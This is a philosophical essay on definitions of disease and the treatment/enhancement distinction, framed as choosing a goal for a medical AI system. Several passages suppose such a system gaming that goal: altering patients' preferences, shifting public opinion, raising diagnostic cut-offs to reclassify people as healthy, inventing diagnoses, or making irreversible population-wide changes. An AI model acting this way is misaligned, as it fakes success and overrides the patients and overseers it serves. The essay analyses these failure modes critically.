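- It could change her surroundings, by fitting gas alarms and sensors that detect spoiled milk.
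- It could change the standard of harm, by persuading her society that smell is a primitive sense nobody needs.

Her nose would work no better in any of the three cases. Yet if the change removed all the harm, she would no longer have a disease under Wakefield's definition.

The first method is less effective under Wakefield's theory than under Nordenfelt's, where the system could delete the climber's ambition, because Wakefield judges harm by social standards. Even if the woman stopped caring about food, her society might still say that she had lost something valuable. But most societies count distress itself as a harm, so a system could make progress on many mental disorders just by making patients mind them less. Social standards also make the third method possible. A system that talked to millions of people every day could shift their opinions more than any psychiatrist could, and a single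 shift would "cure" everyone with the condition at once.

If the designer let each patient judge harm for herself, the system would gain nothing by changing public opinion, but it would have more reason to change the patient's judgment.

The 2020 version of Wakefield's theory rules out some of these routes. It judges harm by a dysfunction's typical effects, so fitting alarms in one woman's kitchen or changing her preferences wouldn't cure her. The system would have to change the standard circumstances or social values for everyone. That would take far too much effort to be worthwhile for one patient, but for a system treating a whole population, it might be easier than restoring millions of people's sense of smell.

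Designers can't solve the problem by altogether forbidding a system to remove the harm without repairing the dysfunction, because people often want that. Glasses let a short-sighted person read the blackboard without repairing the eye, and a ramp gets a wheelchair user into the library without treating her legs. If a system could cure disease only by repairing dysfunctions, it might offer her spinal surgery when she had asked for a ramp.

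Amoretti and Lalumera discuss a similar case from Rachel Cooper, who asks whether a wheelchair user in a town without ramps has a disease or just lives in a badly designed town. Cooper thinks the answer depends partly on which changes to the town would be reasonable, which she considers a practical, economic, ethical and political question. Amoretti and Lalumera reply that a naturalist can count the impaired legs as a disease whatever the town is like. That settles the classification, but not whether the system should work on the legs or the town. The harmful dysfunction analysis doesn't settle this either, because it could count both building the ramp and removing the woman's wish to visit the library as success.

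### Keeping values out of the definition

Taking harm out of the definition of disease is one way to stop a system from removing harm instead of repairing the body. Amoretti and Lalumera defend such a position, which they call value-conscious naturalism. Their definition avoids words such as "harm" or "suffering", but they accept that people rely on values when applying it, for example when choosing a cut-off or a reference class. They think this makes disease no more value-laden than many other scientific concepts. Under the World Health Organization's rules for recording an underlying cause of death, for instance, doctors must choose the cause with prevention in mind, so values affect the record although the definition doesn't mention them.

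This changes who counts as diseased. A person with a blood pressure of 140 over 90 usually feels fine, so they have no disease under a theory that requires suffering or disability in the individual. Under value-conscious naturalism, researchers can compare the risks of high blood pressure with the benefits of treatment across a population. If treatment is cheap and easy, they may set the cut-off so that this person counts as diseased. Values can also make a diagnosis less alarming. In 2014 specialists revised the grading of prostate tumours, partly because patients told they had scored 6 out of 10 feared an aggressive cancer and risked unnecessary treatment.

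Under this theory, the woman who lost her sense of smell would stay on the system's list until it repaired her nose. Changing what she wanted wouldn't remove her from the list, because the value judgements would concern populations and would have been made before her treatment began.

The problem would return if the same system also set the cut-offs. As with Conley and Glackin's criteria, cheaper treatments would give it more people to treat. If its goal were to reduce the number of diseased people, it could instead raise the cut-offs and reclassify thousands of patients as healthy without treating them. Value-conscious naturalism permits people to set cut-offs for practical reasons, so the designer would have to assign that decision to someone other than the system.

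### Two labels instead of one

Taylor objects that the harmful dysfunction analysis leaves out people who need help. Some researchers think that low mood evolved to make people save energy when life is going badly. If so, much depression is painful but not dysfunctional. Taylor cites an estimate that this could be true of up to 80% of cases, because about that many follow a severe setback such as a loss. Under Wakefield's theory, as many as 266 million of the 332 million people in the world with depression would then have no disease, and an AI system told to cure disease would leave them untreated.

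Calling these people dysfunctional would get them treatment, but Taylor thinks it would mislead them. His example is addiction, which some researchers consider a normal response of the brain's reward system to unusually powerful substances. People told they have a brain disease may conclude that they have no control over their choices, although the best treatments rely on that control.

Taylor therefore proposes the bio-institutional account, which combines Wakefield's first condition with a version of Kukla's theory. A *health condition* is a bodily state that isn't a dysfunction but that medicine should help to understand or manage, because this would be best for collective well-being. A *disease* does involve a dysfunction, and medicine should help to understand or manage it for the same reason. Someone is healthy if they have neither. Taylor wants to design concepts that work better,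 rather than describe how doctors already use the words, so textbook entries for warts don't count against him as they do against Wakefield.

An AI system using this account would treat depression whether or not it involved a dysfunction, and would use the disease label as a guide to where to start. It would look for something to repair in a patient with a disease, but would first consider the circumstances of a patient whose low mood was a normal response to losing her job and home. This improves on a definition under which every way of ending a disease is equally good. Typhoid Mary would also become a patient, since managing her infection would clearly be best for collective well-being.

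But the second label creates a new difficulty. Taylor says pregnancy may count as a health condition, because women benefit from medical care during it. He also defines health as the absence of health conditions, so an AI system told to make everyone healthy would have a reason to prevent pregnancies, including wanted ones. Taylor could fairly reply that medicine should manage pregnancy, not eliminate it, and his definition does mention managing. A designer who used his account would therefore have to write the goal as giving each condition the care it needs, because complete health in Taylor's sense would require that nobody be pregnant.

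## The line between treatment and enhancement

A designer could ask an AI system to restore whatever health people have lost and then stop, instead of asking it to make them completely healthy. This smaller task depends on the line between treatment and enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancements as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires.

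The same technology can be used for treatment or enhancement. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for a cyclist with an injury, but enhancement for a healthy cyclist who wants to win races. Most tools that could enhance healthy people also have some therapeutic use, so a designer couldn't limit an AI system to treatment just by restricting its tools. The system would need information about what, if anything, was wrong with each patient.

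People also draw the line for different purposes. Some use it to separate permissible interventions from impermissible ones, according to a literature review quoted in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*. Others use it to decide what doctors must offer or what insurers should pay for. An argument that supports the line for one purpose may not support it for another.

### Daniels's argument from fair opportunity

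The American philosopher Norman Daniels offered the best-known argument for the line in the 1980s. He wanted to explain why health care is special compared with other things people want, and he found the explanation in John Rawls's theory of justice, which requires fair equality of opportunity. His argument has four steps:

1. Every society has a range of life plans that its members could reasonably choose.
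2. A person's fair share of that range consists of the plans that their talents and skills would open to them if they were healthy.
3. Disease and disability reduce that share by impairing normal functioning.
4. A just society protects people's fair shares, so it owes them health care that maintains or restores normal functioning.

A pianist who develops arthritis in her hands loses a career that her talent had made possible. Someone who never had musical talent can't have that career either, but hasn't lost anything that health care should restore. As *Normal Functioning and the Treatment/Enhancement Distinction* (2014) points out, Daniels's model requires society to provide care but also limits how much it must provide.

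Daniels relies on a concept of normal functioning like Boorse's, so the dispute over reference classes applies to his account too. But he adds a reason to treat disease, which Boorse's four clauses lack. An AI system could use that reason to set priorities, treating first the diseases that most restrict people's lives. A cherry angioma would be a low priority. The system could stop when disease no longer reduced anyone's opportunities, even if a pathologist could still find dead cells.

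The second step also helps with a problem about gifted people. Suppose a stroke leaves a brilliant mathematician with an average memory. If normal functioning means the typical range for her age and sex, she is already normal and the system has nothing to restore. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports the opposite difficulty, with critics asking why, if champions can claim treatment that returns them to their own level, bringing everyone else up to that level shouldn't count as health care too. Daniels can answer that the mathematician has lost part of her own fair share, while other people never had her talents. But this answer assumes that talents are fixed before medicine begins, and an AI system that could edit genes could change the talents it was supposed to use to measure each person's share.

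### Two boys of the same height

The two equally short boys described earlier, one with a growth hormone deficiency and one with short parents, are a harder case for Daniels. Suppose doctors expect both to reach the same adult height without treatment. Only the boy with the deficiency has a disease, so on Daniels's argument only he has a claim to growth hormone.

But both boys stand to lose the same opportunities. An essay in The New Atlantis notes that neither is responsible for his height, and that both will face the same taunting at school and disadvantages in dating. It is equally reasonable for each to want treatment in a society that often prefers tall people. If health care matters because it protects opportunity, it is hard to see why the cause of a boy's shortness should decide whether he gets help.

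In *From Chance to Choice*, Daniels and his co-authors Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler admit that there is something "morally arbitrary" about addressing disadvantages that come from disease while ignoring those that come from a normal but unlucky endowment. They still recommend the line between treatment and enhancement to policymakers as a rule of thumb. *Equality and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* argues that neither of their rationales justifies it.

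Daniels's second step allows the reply that fair equality of opportunity doesn't require equal endowments, and that the healthy boy has all the opportunities his own body would give him. This is consistent, but it assumes that a height inherited from short parents belongs to a boy's fair share while a height caused by a faulty gland doesn't. Since an inherited mutation can also cause a faulty gland, the assumption depends on counting only the second condition as a disease, which is the distinction the argument from opportunity was supposed to justify.

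Doctors have more practical reasons for restraint. *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology* recommends telling families that height gains are modest and vary from child to child, that there is little evidence of psychological or social benefit, and that counselling or no treatment may be a reasonable choice. It also warns against encouraging the belief that taller is better. These are good reasons to hesitate, but most concern how well the drug works, and they would apply equally to a child with a disease who would benefit little from it.

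### A height threshold for healthy children

Regulators have already had to decide whether healthy short children should get growth hormone. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Eli Lilly's growth hormone, Humatrope, for "idiopathic short stature", meaning shortness without a known cause. The Pink Sheet's *Humatrope for short stature* gives the approval date as July 25.

By then, doctors had been giving the hormone to children with growth-stunting diseases for 16 years, including some who did not lack it. *Case and Commentary* (2005) notes that children with Turner syndrome, a chromosomal condition, or with failing kidneys have no hormone deficiency but routinely receive the hormone because it helps them grow. The approval extended treatment to children with no diagnosed disease.

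The Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids* reported that these children could hope to gain one to three inches from up to six injections a week over several years. Lilly had sought approval for boys with a predicted adult height under 5 feet 3 inches and girls with one under 4 feet 11. The company counted about 400,000 such children aged 7 to 15 but expected to treat only about a tenth of them.

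According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, revised in 2023, a child without growth hormone deficiency qualifies for the hormone if their height is more than 2.25 standard deviations below the mean and their growth rate makes a normal adult height unlikely. If heights follow a bell curve, about 1.2% of children are that short. The recommended weekly dose for these children is up to 0.37 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, compared with 0.18 to 0.30 for children with the deficiency, so a healthy child may receive a higher dose than a child with the deficiency.

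FDA officials denied that they had approved an enhancement. The agency's head of endocrinology told reporters, "This is not cosmetic use." In The Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003), FDA commissioner Mark McClellan says the decision involved no "fundamental judgments, philosophical or otherwise" about short stature. The agency had asked whether Humatrope was safe and whether it increased growth in some of the shortest children.

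McClellan may well have described the agency's procedure correctly, but a finding that a drug makes children taller doesn't determine how short a child should be to receive it. Choosing 2.25 standard deviations required some view about who needed help, and *Case and Commentary* calls that cut-off arbitrary. It proposes instead to find the adult height below which people have physical limitations and offer treatment to any child unlikely to reach it, whatever the diagnosis. That standard would treat the two boys alike. It would also ignore the teasing, which doesn't depend on whether a boy will have physical limitations as an adult.

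European regulators were slower to approve such treatment. In September 2026, Novo Nordisk announced in *Novo's once-weekly Sogroya (somapacitan) receives positive CHMP opinion in Europe* that the European Union's medicines committee had backed its growth hormone for children with idiopathic short stature. If approved, it would be the EU's first growth hormone for that condition. So for more than 23 years, the United States had a drug approved for healthy short children and the EU did not.

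An AI system that used the American threshold would treat a boy 2.3 standard deviations below the mean but not a boy at 2.2, although their heights would differ by less than a centimetre. Any cut-off has this effect. This one is also relative to the mean, so if officials recalculated the height chart after each round of treatment, the system would face the same moving average as under Boorse's theory.

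### Vaccines and other prevention

Critics of the line often bring up vaccines. A measles vaccine gives a healthy child resistance to measles that the child didn't have before. If treatment means returning people to normal functioning, this looks like enhancement, yet almost everyone considers vaccination a proper part of medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists prevention as a serious problem for any account of the line that relies on normal functioning.

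Defenders can reply that the line depends on what an intervention is for. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* quotes Daniels's definition of treatment, which covers services meant to prevent diseases as well as to cure or relieve them. *Ethical issues in enhancement* describes a similar scheme in which preventing disease isn't therapy but is still appropriate for doctors, and only interventions that go beyond prevention count as enhancement. Measles is a disease, so the vaccine falls on the permitted side of the line.

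This reply works for vaccines, but it means the line no longer limits how much a system may change a healthy body. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a disease-based account would permit a genetic "vaccine" against predictable muscle damage even if it made muscles more resistant than normal. By the same reasoning, it would count as prevention if an AI system replaced everyone's bones with unbreakable ones to avoid fractures, or removed healthy organs that might one day develop cancer.

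A designer could require a diagnosable risk before allowing such changes, which would stop a system from strengthening muscles that were in no danger. But a capable system could probably find some measurable risk, like the fatty streaks in young people's arteries, in nearly every organ of every person. The doctors' adage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, "If it ain't broke, don't fix it", would do little to restrain a system that can predict how every part of the body will eventually fail.

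### Treatment as one kind of enhancement

Some philosophers reject the line because they think treatment and enhancement matter for the same reason. In *Disability, Enhancement and the Harm-Benefit Continuum*, Bortolotti and Harris (2006) ask readers to imagine that they could make sure their future child is healthy by following a doctor's advice on diet and lifestyle. They then ask whether it would make a difference if the method were genetic engineering instead, and if the child would also have above-average intelligence.

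The second case changes both the method and the size of the benefit. John Harris thinks neither change makes a moral difference in itself. In his view, people should repair a dysfunction because doing so prevents harm or brings a benefit. Improving a healthy function can bring a benefit too, so if repairing dysfunctions is a duty, enhancement can also be one.

One reply is that having a reason to do something doesn't make it a duty. Music lessons may benefit a child, but parents who don't arrange them haven't wronged anyone. Harris could answer that the same is true of very minor treatments, and that whether there is a duty depends in both cases on the size of the benefit. That seems right about the reasons for helping someone, but it doesn't follow that a doctor or a machine whose job is to treat disease should also try to benefit people in every other way.

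Julian Savulescu and his co-authors include treatment in the definition of enhancement. On their welfarist account, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that "increases the chances of leading a good life" in the relevant circumstances. Setting a broken leg and giving a healthy person a drug that improves memory are both enhancements by this definition. Azevedo (2016) explains that Savulescu and Guy Kahane also extend "disability" to any state that can make someone's life worse, including disease.

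The welfarist account easily handles the case of the two short boys. If being short makes both lives worse to the same extent, both boys have the same disability and the same claim to help. The account also fits how people treat their own bodies. Savulescu points out that people have always changed their bodies to express their creativity and values, for example with tattoos and piercings, and that sports authorities permit some effective performance enhancers.

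One objection to the definition, raised in a discussion published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, is that it is extremely broad. It could cover nutrition, sports training, academic study and moral teaching as well as all good medicine. This isn't decisive against the definition itself, because Savulescu and his co-authors can accept that a good education enhances people. But the breadth matters if the definition becomes an AI system's goal. The system's task would include everything that affects how well people live, and it would need a theory of the good life before it could treat anyone. If that theory valued contentment above all else, the system would have the same reason to remove the climber's love of mountains as it had under Nordenfelt's theory.

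Azevedo replies to the welfarists that people can support human well-being and still distinguish treatment from enhancement. This is plausible, because two activities can serve the same value and still be different jobs. Firefighters and teachers both improve people's lives, but that doesn't mean a fire brigade should run schools. Even if Savulescu is right that enhancement and treatment are equally valuable, a designer could have good reasons to assign only treatment to an AI system.

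### Why disease might come first

In *Reproductive Choice, Enhancement, and the Moral Continuum Argument*, Malmqvist (2013) argues on three grounds against the view that only the amount of well-being matters when choosing the genetic makeup of future people. First, the view relies on too simple an idea of why disease is bad. Second, it assumes that people can pursue enhancement as accurately as they can avoid disease. Third, it leaves out that avoiding disease tends to be more urgent as a matter of justice.

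The point about accuracy is probably the most useful for an AI system. Preventing a fatal childhood disease has a clear goal, but anyone trying to give a child a better life must first guess which traits will improve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an enhancement that speeds up reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make a commercial pilot more likely to make errors. A system could therefore change someone's nervous system exactly as intended and still make that person worse at their job.

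The accuracy argument doesn't apply equally to every enhancement, though. Doctors can measure a healthy boy's growth as accurately as a hormone-deficient boy's. Urgency doesn't exactly match the line between treatment and enhancement either. A wart is a disease, but few people would think removing one was more urgent than helping a healthy person whose extreme shortness made daily life difficult. Malmqvist says only that avoiding disease *tends* to be more urgent, and he grants that none of his reasons establishes a firm line. They support putting most diseases ahead of most enhancements, so they could help a system set priorities, but not decide which enhancements to exclude.

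### Contraception and chloroform

Another argument for the line is that doctors have always aimed to fight disease and promote health, so enhancement is not their business. Boorse, though the leading naturalist, argues in *Goals of Medicine* that medical tradition shows the opposite.

He interprets "fighting disease" broadly, to include preventing pathological conditions, making them less severe and relieving their bad effects. He then looks for accepted treatments that do none of these, and finds one at each of the two points where he thinks the medical tradition could have begun.

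If the medical tradition began with Hippocratic medicine in ancient Greece, it accepted contraception from the start. The Hippocratic writings include a contraceptive recipe, and Boorse says doctors accepted contraception for reasons unrelated to health. It doesn't matter to him whether such recipes worked, because if past doctors are to serve as moral examples, what matters is what they thought they were doing.

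If the tradition began in the second half of the 19th century, one of its original treatments was pain relief in childbirth. Queen Victoria took chloroform for the birth of her last child in 1857. Labour usually hurts, so on Boorse's theory the pain is normal and relieving it doesn't treat a disease. Some doctors objected to anaesthesia for a similar reason, calling the pain of labour "physiological", while others objected on religious grounds.

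Reading glasses are a more ordinary example. The eyes of most people lose the ability to focus on near objects as they age, so Boorse's theory counts this loss as normal after a certain age. Nobody objects that correcting it isn't medicine. (He notes that the example would disappear if the theory judged all adults by the standards of young ones.)

Boorse thinks the line between disease and health is a matter of fact, but he concludes that medical tradition can't limit doctors to promoting health when they could use their knowledge to benefit patients in other ways. This removes one common argument against enhancement, though it doesn't show that any particular enhancement is a good idea.

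An AI system strictly limited to treatment would therefore refuse to provide some widely accepted medicine, such as contraceptives and pain relief in normal labour. Boorse makes the same objection to a proposal by the bioethicists Miller, Brody and Chung, who limit doctors' duty to relieve pain to conditions that qualify as "maladies". They also say that pregnancy isn't a malady, so their rule would exclude anaesthesia in childbirth. A designer could add exceptions for these cases, but they would be based on what patients reasonably want, not on a definition of disease.

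Boorse writes about doctors who use their knowledge for the benefit of particular patients. A woman who receives contraception has usually asked for it. His argument would allow an AI system to provide it on the same terms, but would not support a system that decided on its own to sterilise people for their benefit.

### One boy's case from three perspectives

A demonstration with an early language model shows how much the treatment decision can depend on whose values a system uses. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) begin with an eight-year-old boy whose treatment they consider uncontroversial. He is shorter than at least 97% of boys his age. In a test that should stimulate the release of growth hormone, his level stays below 2, when American doctors expect more than 10. He also has a rare mutation that disables the hormone's gene.

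Their harder case is a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile. His hormone level peaks at 8 in the same test. He has no known cause of shortness, genetic or otherwise, and his bones are as mature as a 15-year-old's, so he isn't just growing late. He would need daily injections for two years, at doses above the body's natural level. A doctor might weigh rare side effects against little or no gain in height, while the boy might think even a chance of two more centimetres was worth the effort.

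Yu and colleagues gave this case to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, and told it to take the perspective of the boy's doctor, insurance company or parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when acting as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when acting as an insurer.

This case shows that the boy's medical facts were compatible with opposite recommendations. It was a single illustration, not a measured study, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The result is not very surprising, since a person asked to argue for an insurer would probably do the same as GPT-4.

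They don't even settle whether giving him the hormone would be treatment. His peak of 8 is below the American threshold of 10, so an American doctor could diagnose a deficiency. In many other countries the threshold is 7, and by that standard his hormone level is normal and the injections would be an enhancement. He also wouldn't qualify under the FDA's rule for healthy short children, because a boy at the 10th percentile is only about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. Someone would have to choose the threshold before an AI system could tell whether the injections were treatment or enhancement.

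Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, ran a more systematic test on a different question. Harvard Magazine reports that he decided which patient to prioritise in each of 200 pairs drawn from 1,000 simulated cases, then compared his choices with those of GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three did well on simple cases but agreed with him much less often on ambiguous ones. When he gave the models examples of his decisions, GPT-4 came closer to his choices and Claude moved further away. Kohane was the only expert, so the test measured agreement with one person, and the companies have since replaced the models. Still, the result suggests that giving a model examples of a norm may not have the effect the designer intends.

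### A limit that someone has to supply

Ray (2013), in *Justice in health care*, argues that the treatment/enhancement distinction can't support conclusions about justice by itself. It can sort interventions into two groups only after someone has decided what counts as disease and proper functioning, and what health care is for. The moral conclusions depend mostly on those decisions. In Ray's view, the line is arbitrary when a healthy person suffers from the same state that doctors consider a problem in a patient, such as short stature in a boy.

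For a designer, this is less of a defeat than it is for someone who hoped that the line would show which short boy deserved help. Insurers already write norms that a machine could follow without any theory of disease. Aetna's *Growth Hormone (GH) and Growth Hormone Antagonists* includes a rule for children with a deficiency in SHOX, a gene involved in bone growth. After a genetic test confirms the diagnosis, a child whose bones can still grow qualifies in either of two ways:

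- The child's height is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean, and their growth over one year is more than 1 below.
- The child's growth over one year is more than 2 standard deviations below the mean.

A rule like this gives a system a definite list of patients. The system can follow the rule without evaluating whether the company had good reasons for choosing these numbers.

The rule would limit the AI system only if someone other than the system controlled the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an approach on which treatment is whatever the medical profession endorses. It objects that doctors have always been good at turning new problems into medical ones, and that it isn't hard to invent new maladies to justify an enhancement. An AI system that could propose diagnoses could do this much faster, so the people who set the norm would have to approve any new diagnoses.

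A designer could use such a norm to limit what the system did on its own initiative, without claiming that everything beyond it was wrong. The system would give growth hormone to children who met the threshold and leave decisions about other short children to their families and doctors. It could still provide contraception or pain relief in labour when a patient asked. If the threshold was too strict, parents could ask for an exception while their child was still growing, whereas without a threshold the system might irreversibly make a whole generation taller before anyone had asked it to.

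## Working without a single definition of disease

An insurer can apply a rule about growth hormone without any theory of disease, and some writers think most medical decisions could be made the same way. In 1993 Germund Hesslow argued that medicine doesn't need a concept of disease for most purposes. *Defining ‘health’ and ‘disease’* (Ereshefsky, 2009) retells Hesslow's main analogy. A woman complains to a mechanic that her car is defective because it accelerates more slowly than a friend's car of the same model. The mechanic replies that nothing is wrong with it, since the valves in the two cars are adjusted differently. They don't have to agree on whether the car is defective, because she only needs to say that she wants more acceleration.

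As Schwartz explains the argument, the mechanic should tell her about any drawbacks, such as higher fuel consumption, without debating the word. Similarly, a doctor needs to know whether a condition has consequences the patient doesn't want, and whether a safe and effective treatment exists. By this test, a doctor would ask the same questions about both equally short boys, and the cause of their shortness would matter only if it affected how well the hormone worked.

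*What Is a Disease for Doctors?* lists four purposes that Hesslow thought a definition of disease might serve: starting a diagnosis or treatment, securing welfare, excusing people from work and, in mental illness, relieving them of moral and legal responsibility. He argued that the real aim of insurance is to spread the risk of events that are costly, hard to predict, outside a person's control and unwanted by almost everyone. House fires and many diseases fit that description. Short-sightedness is a dysfunction on Boorse's theory, but it is common and cheap to correct, so insurers have little reason to cover it.

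Schwartz answers with Daniels's argument from fair opportunity. If lead in a house would reduce a child's IQ from 130 to 120, removing it protects a talent the child already has. A pill that raised a healthy child's IQ from 90 to 120 would do more good, and for a child who started lower, but Schwartz counts it as enhancement, which fair opportunity doesn't require. This gives society a reason to care about disease as such. But the earlier objection still applies, because the two short boys stand to lose the same opportunities. Hesslow therefore seems to have the better case about individual treatment.

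His argument is less useful for an AI system told to cure disease across a population. The mechanic has a customer who has said what she wants, but the system's designers used the word "disease" because they couldn't ask everyone what they wanted. If they drop the word, they need another way to specify where the system should look.

### Stating facts and values separately

Ereshefsky develops Hesslow's idea into a general proposal. He thinks that in disputed cases people should stop asking whether a condition is a disease and instead make two kinds of statement. A *state description* reports a physical or psychological state, such as the amount of calcium in a patient's tissues, without words like "normal", "natural" and "dysfunction". In a *normative claim*, people say explicitly whether they value or disvalue that state.

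His main example is deafness. Many people consider it a disease, but some deaf people disagree, because deafness sharpens their other senses, spares them noise and makes them part of the deaf community. Both sides accept the same facts about hearing and disagree about whether deafness is bad. Arguing about the word "disease" makes it harder to see how much they agree on.

Ereshefsky also thinks the main theories fail by their own standards. Naturalists rely on biology to identify the natural state of an organism, but biologists sort organisms into species by ancestry, not by a shared design. When geneticists plant identical corn seeds in different soils, they record how each plant grows without calling any of the results the natural one. Physiology textbooks do describe a standard heart, but Ereshefsky says this is an idealisation that researchers use as a starting point for modelling real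 hearts. Boorse reasonably replies, with Schwartz's support, that textbooks contain many successful generalisations, such as the paths and functions of the nerves in the human head, and that doctors would lose a lot by giving them up.

Ereshefsky argues against Wakefield's hybrid theory using the hypothesis that natural selection favoured orgasm in men and that women's orgasms are a by-product. If that is right, no selected-effect function has failed in a woman who can't have an orgasm, so she is healthy under Wakefield's theory, however much she minds. Taylor's extra label for health conditions could cover her, but Ereshefsky's approach doesn't need one. Under that approach, her doctor would describe her state, ask whether she wants it changed and see whether anything would help.

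Descriptions of the body can contain hidden values, as when biologists describe sperm as active and eggs as passive. Ereshefsky accepts this objection, and claims only that values are easier to notice when people have to state them separately. He doesn't propose abolishing the word "disease" in ordinary speech. Similarly, biologists disagree about what a species is, so they explain what they mean by "species" in technical papers but use the word freely elsewhere.

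### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Schwartz agrees that the present concept of disease is vague, but he would rather replace it than do without one. He follows the philosophers W.V.O. Quine and Rudolf Carnap, who thought that philosophers should work out what makes a troublesome word useful, then give it a clearer definition that serves the same purpose. Two definitions can then both be worth having, because they serve different purposes. Biologists need a concept of health to say when their generalisations apply. The generalisation that human hearts keep the tissues supplied with blood, for example, doesn't hold for people with heart failure. Biologists can't always just describe what typically happens, since perhaps only one turtle egg in a thousand becomes a healthy adult.

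Any new definition of disease will be arbitrary in places. Schwartz compares this with fraud, which legislators could have defined in several ways, although courts can justly imprison people under the definition they chose. This arbitrariness is easier to accept in law because people can read the definition in advance and appeal against a verdict. A designer who wanted to defend a medical AI system on the same grounds would have to provide similar protections.

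Kukla (2022), in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?*, argues that a single definition of disease is hopeless because people use the concept for such different purposes. On Kukla's pluralist view, calling a condition a disease is appropriate if the condition is pathological by medicine's own standards and handling it at least partly as a medical matter serves legitimate goals.

But purposes can conflict. Lalumera (2025), in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy*, argues that philosophers should help to rank them, a task she calls "conceptual choice". She compares it to running a company. Engineers may build a product that does exactly what the specification requires, but managers still have to ask whether it is worth making, who it is for and whether something else is more urgent. She finds three broad aims behind concepts of health in medicine:

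- to record everything that affects people's health, including poverty and social ties;
- to find out whether a treatment improves patients' lives in ways unrelated to the disease;
- to compare how much benefit different kinds of health spending produce.

Researchers have defined health in several ways, including as the absence of disease, as well-being and as the ability to function. In 2011, Machteld Huber and colleagues proposed defining it as a person's capacity to adapt and look after themselves when they meet physical, emotional or social difficulties. By that definition, an 85-year-old with diabetes and arthritis who runs her own household may be healthy. An AI system that defined health as the absence of disease would start treating her arthritis, while one that used Huber's definition might leave it untreated. A system using Huber's definition could also teach people to cope with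 illnesses it could cure.

Lalumera also asks whether the people promoting an aim are entitled to set it. This question is more pressing for an AI system than for a research team. Researchers who dislike one concept of health can use another in their next study, but a system acting on a whole population would apply the same concept to everyone.

### Whether diseases have anything in common

These proposals assume that people are free to decide what "disease" should mean. In *What We Argue about when We Argue about Disease*, Fagerberg (2023) suggests that the word may already refer to something in nature, whatever people think it means.

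Her evidence is the way philosophers argue. Most of them say they are describing how people use a word, but they analyse different words, switch between doctors' usage and the public's, and correct people who don't use the word as their theory predicts. Boorse, for instance, once counted limitations caused by environmental agents as diseases so that his theory would cover tooth decay, which nearly everyone has. In 2014 he dropped that clause because it wasn't "worth the criticism it evoked", although dentists still treat tooth decay as a disease. (Without the clause, his theory also loses its best defence against an AI system that weakens everyone's kidneys with a pollutant.)

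Studying disease without a single definition makes sense if disease is a "real kind", a category whose members share many properties for some underlying reason. Lions are a real kind, so someone who sees a large animal with a tufted tail can infer that it is probably a lion and therefore eats meat. If disease is like this, philosophers who define it differently could still be discussing the same thing, and all of them could be partly wrong about it.

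Fagerberg offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't say in the paper what the shared properties are. The evidence for it is fairly weak, because people can argue confidently about a category that doesn't exist.

Maung (2025), in *The Disunity of Disease*, gives three reasons to doubt the hypothesis, one of which is that diseases differ too much. Brittle bone disease, pancreatic cancer, patchy hair loss and agoraphobia have different causes, mechanisms and treatments. In some cancers, cells resist dying, while in some dementias they die too fast. In Maung's view, dysfunction doesn't unite these conditions any more than brokenness unites broken things.

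Another reason is that organisations often classify conditions for practical or moral purposes. In 2008 the Obesity Society considered whether obesity was a disease. Experts disagreed about the biology, but the society based its answer on whether the label would do more good than harm, considering stigma, insurance and treatment programmes. Infertility came to be classified as a disease partly so that people could access new reproductive technologies.

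Maung's last argument is that earlier attempts to find a common basis for disease have failed. Doctors looked for it in the bodily humours, then in damaged tissue, then in germs. Inflammation is a more recent candidate, but it also occurs in healthy processes such as growth and menstruation. Maung admits that past failure doesn't prove that future attempts will fail.

The argument about classification is weaker than it looks, because Fagerberg can say that organisations make mistakes about what counts as a disease, as they could if they voted on which metals were gold. The diversity of diseases is harder for her to explain, and Maung seems more likely to be right.

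Maung thinks disease is instead an "institutional kind", like crime. An assault is a real event, but it is a crime only because of legal institutions. Similarly, a condition is a disease because of how health-care institutions deal with it. Particular diseases can still be real kinds. De Canson (2026) argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that each disease has a mechanism that explains why its symptoms, prognosis and response to treatment tend to occur together. De Canson takes no position on whether all diseases together form a kind.

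If Fagerberg is right, an AI system might discover through research what disease is and then correct people's lists of diseases. There is no such discovery to make if Maung is right. The system could learn a lot from knowing that someone has malaria, but very little about causes or treatments from knowing only that someone has a disease. In that case, researchers would lose little by giving the system a list of particular conditions instead of a general definition.

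### What people call a disease

Philosophers often test definitions of disease against their own sense of what counts as one. Veit (2021), in *Experimental philosophy of medicine and the concepts of health and disease*, argues that they should find out whether other people share that sense. Several definitions can fit the clear cases equally well, so philosophers need more clear cases to choose between them. Surveys would supply these cases if they found wide agreement. Deep disagreement would favour theories that tie disease to human interests, or suggest that people use several concepts.

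The largest survey discussed here took place in Finland in 2010. For *What is a disease?* (2012), Tikkinen, Leinonen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,000 members of the public, 1,500 doctors, 1,500 nurses and all 200 members of parliament, and 3,280 people replied. The questionnaire listed 60 "states of being" and asked how far people agreed that each was a disease.

| Result in all four groups | States |
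|---|---|
| At least 80% said it was a disease | 12 states, including breast cancer, malaria, schizophrenia, osteoporosis and autism |
| At least 80% said it wasn't | Wrinkles, grief, smoking, homosexuality, ageing |
| At least 20% said it was and at least 20% said it wasn't | Premenstrual syndrome, erectile dysfunction, infertility, menopause, age-related muscle loss, malnutrition, lactose intolerance, needing glasses, drug addiction, gambling addiction |

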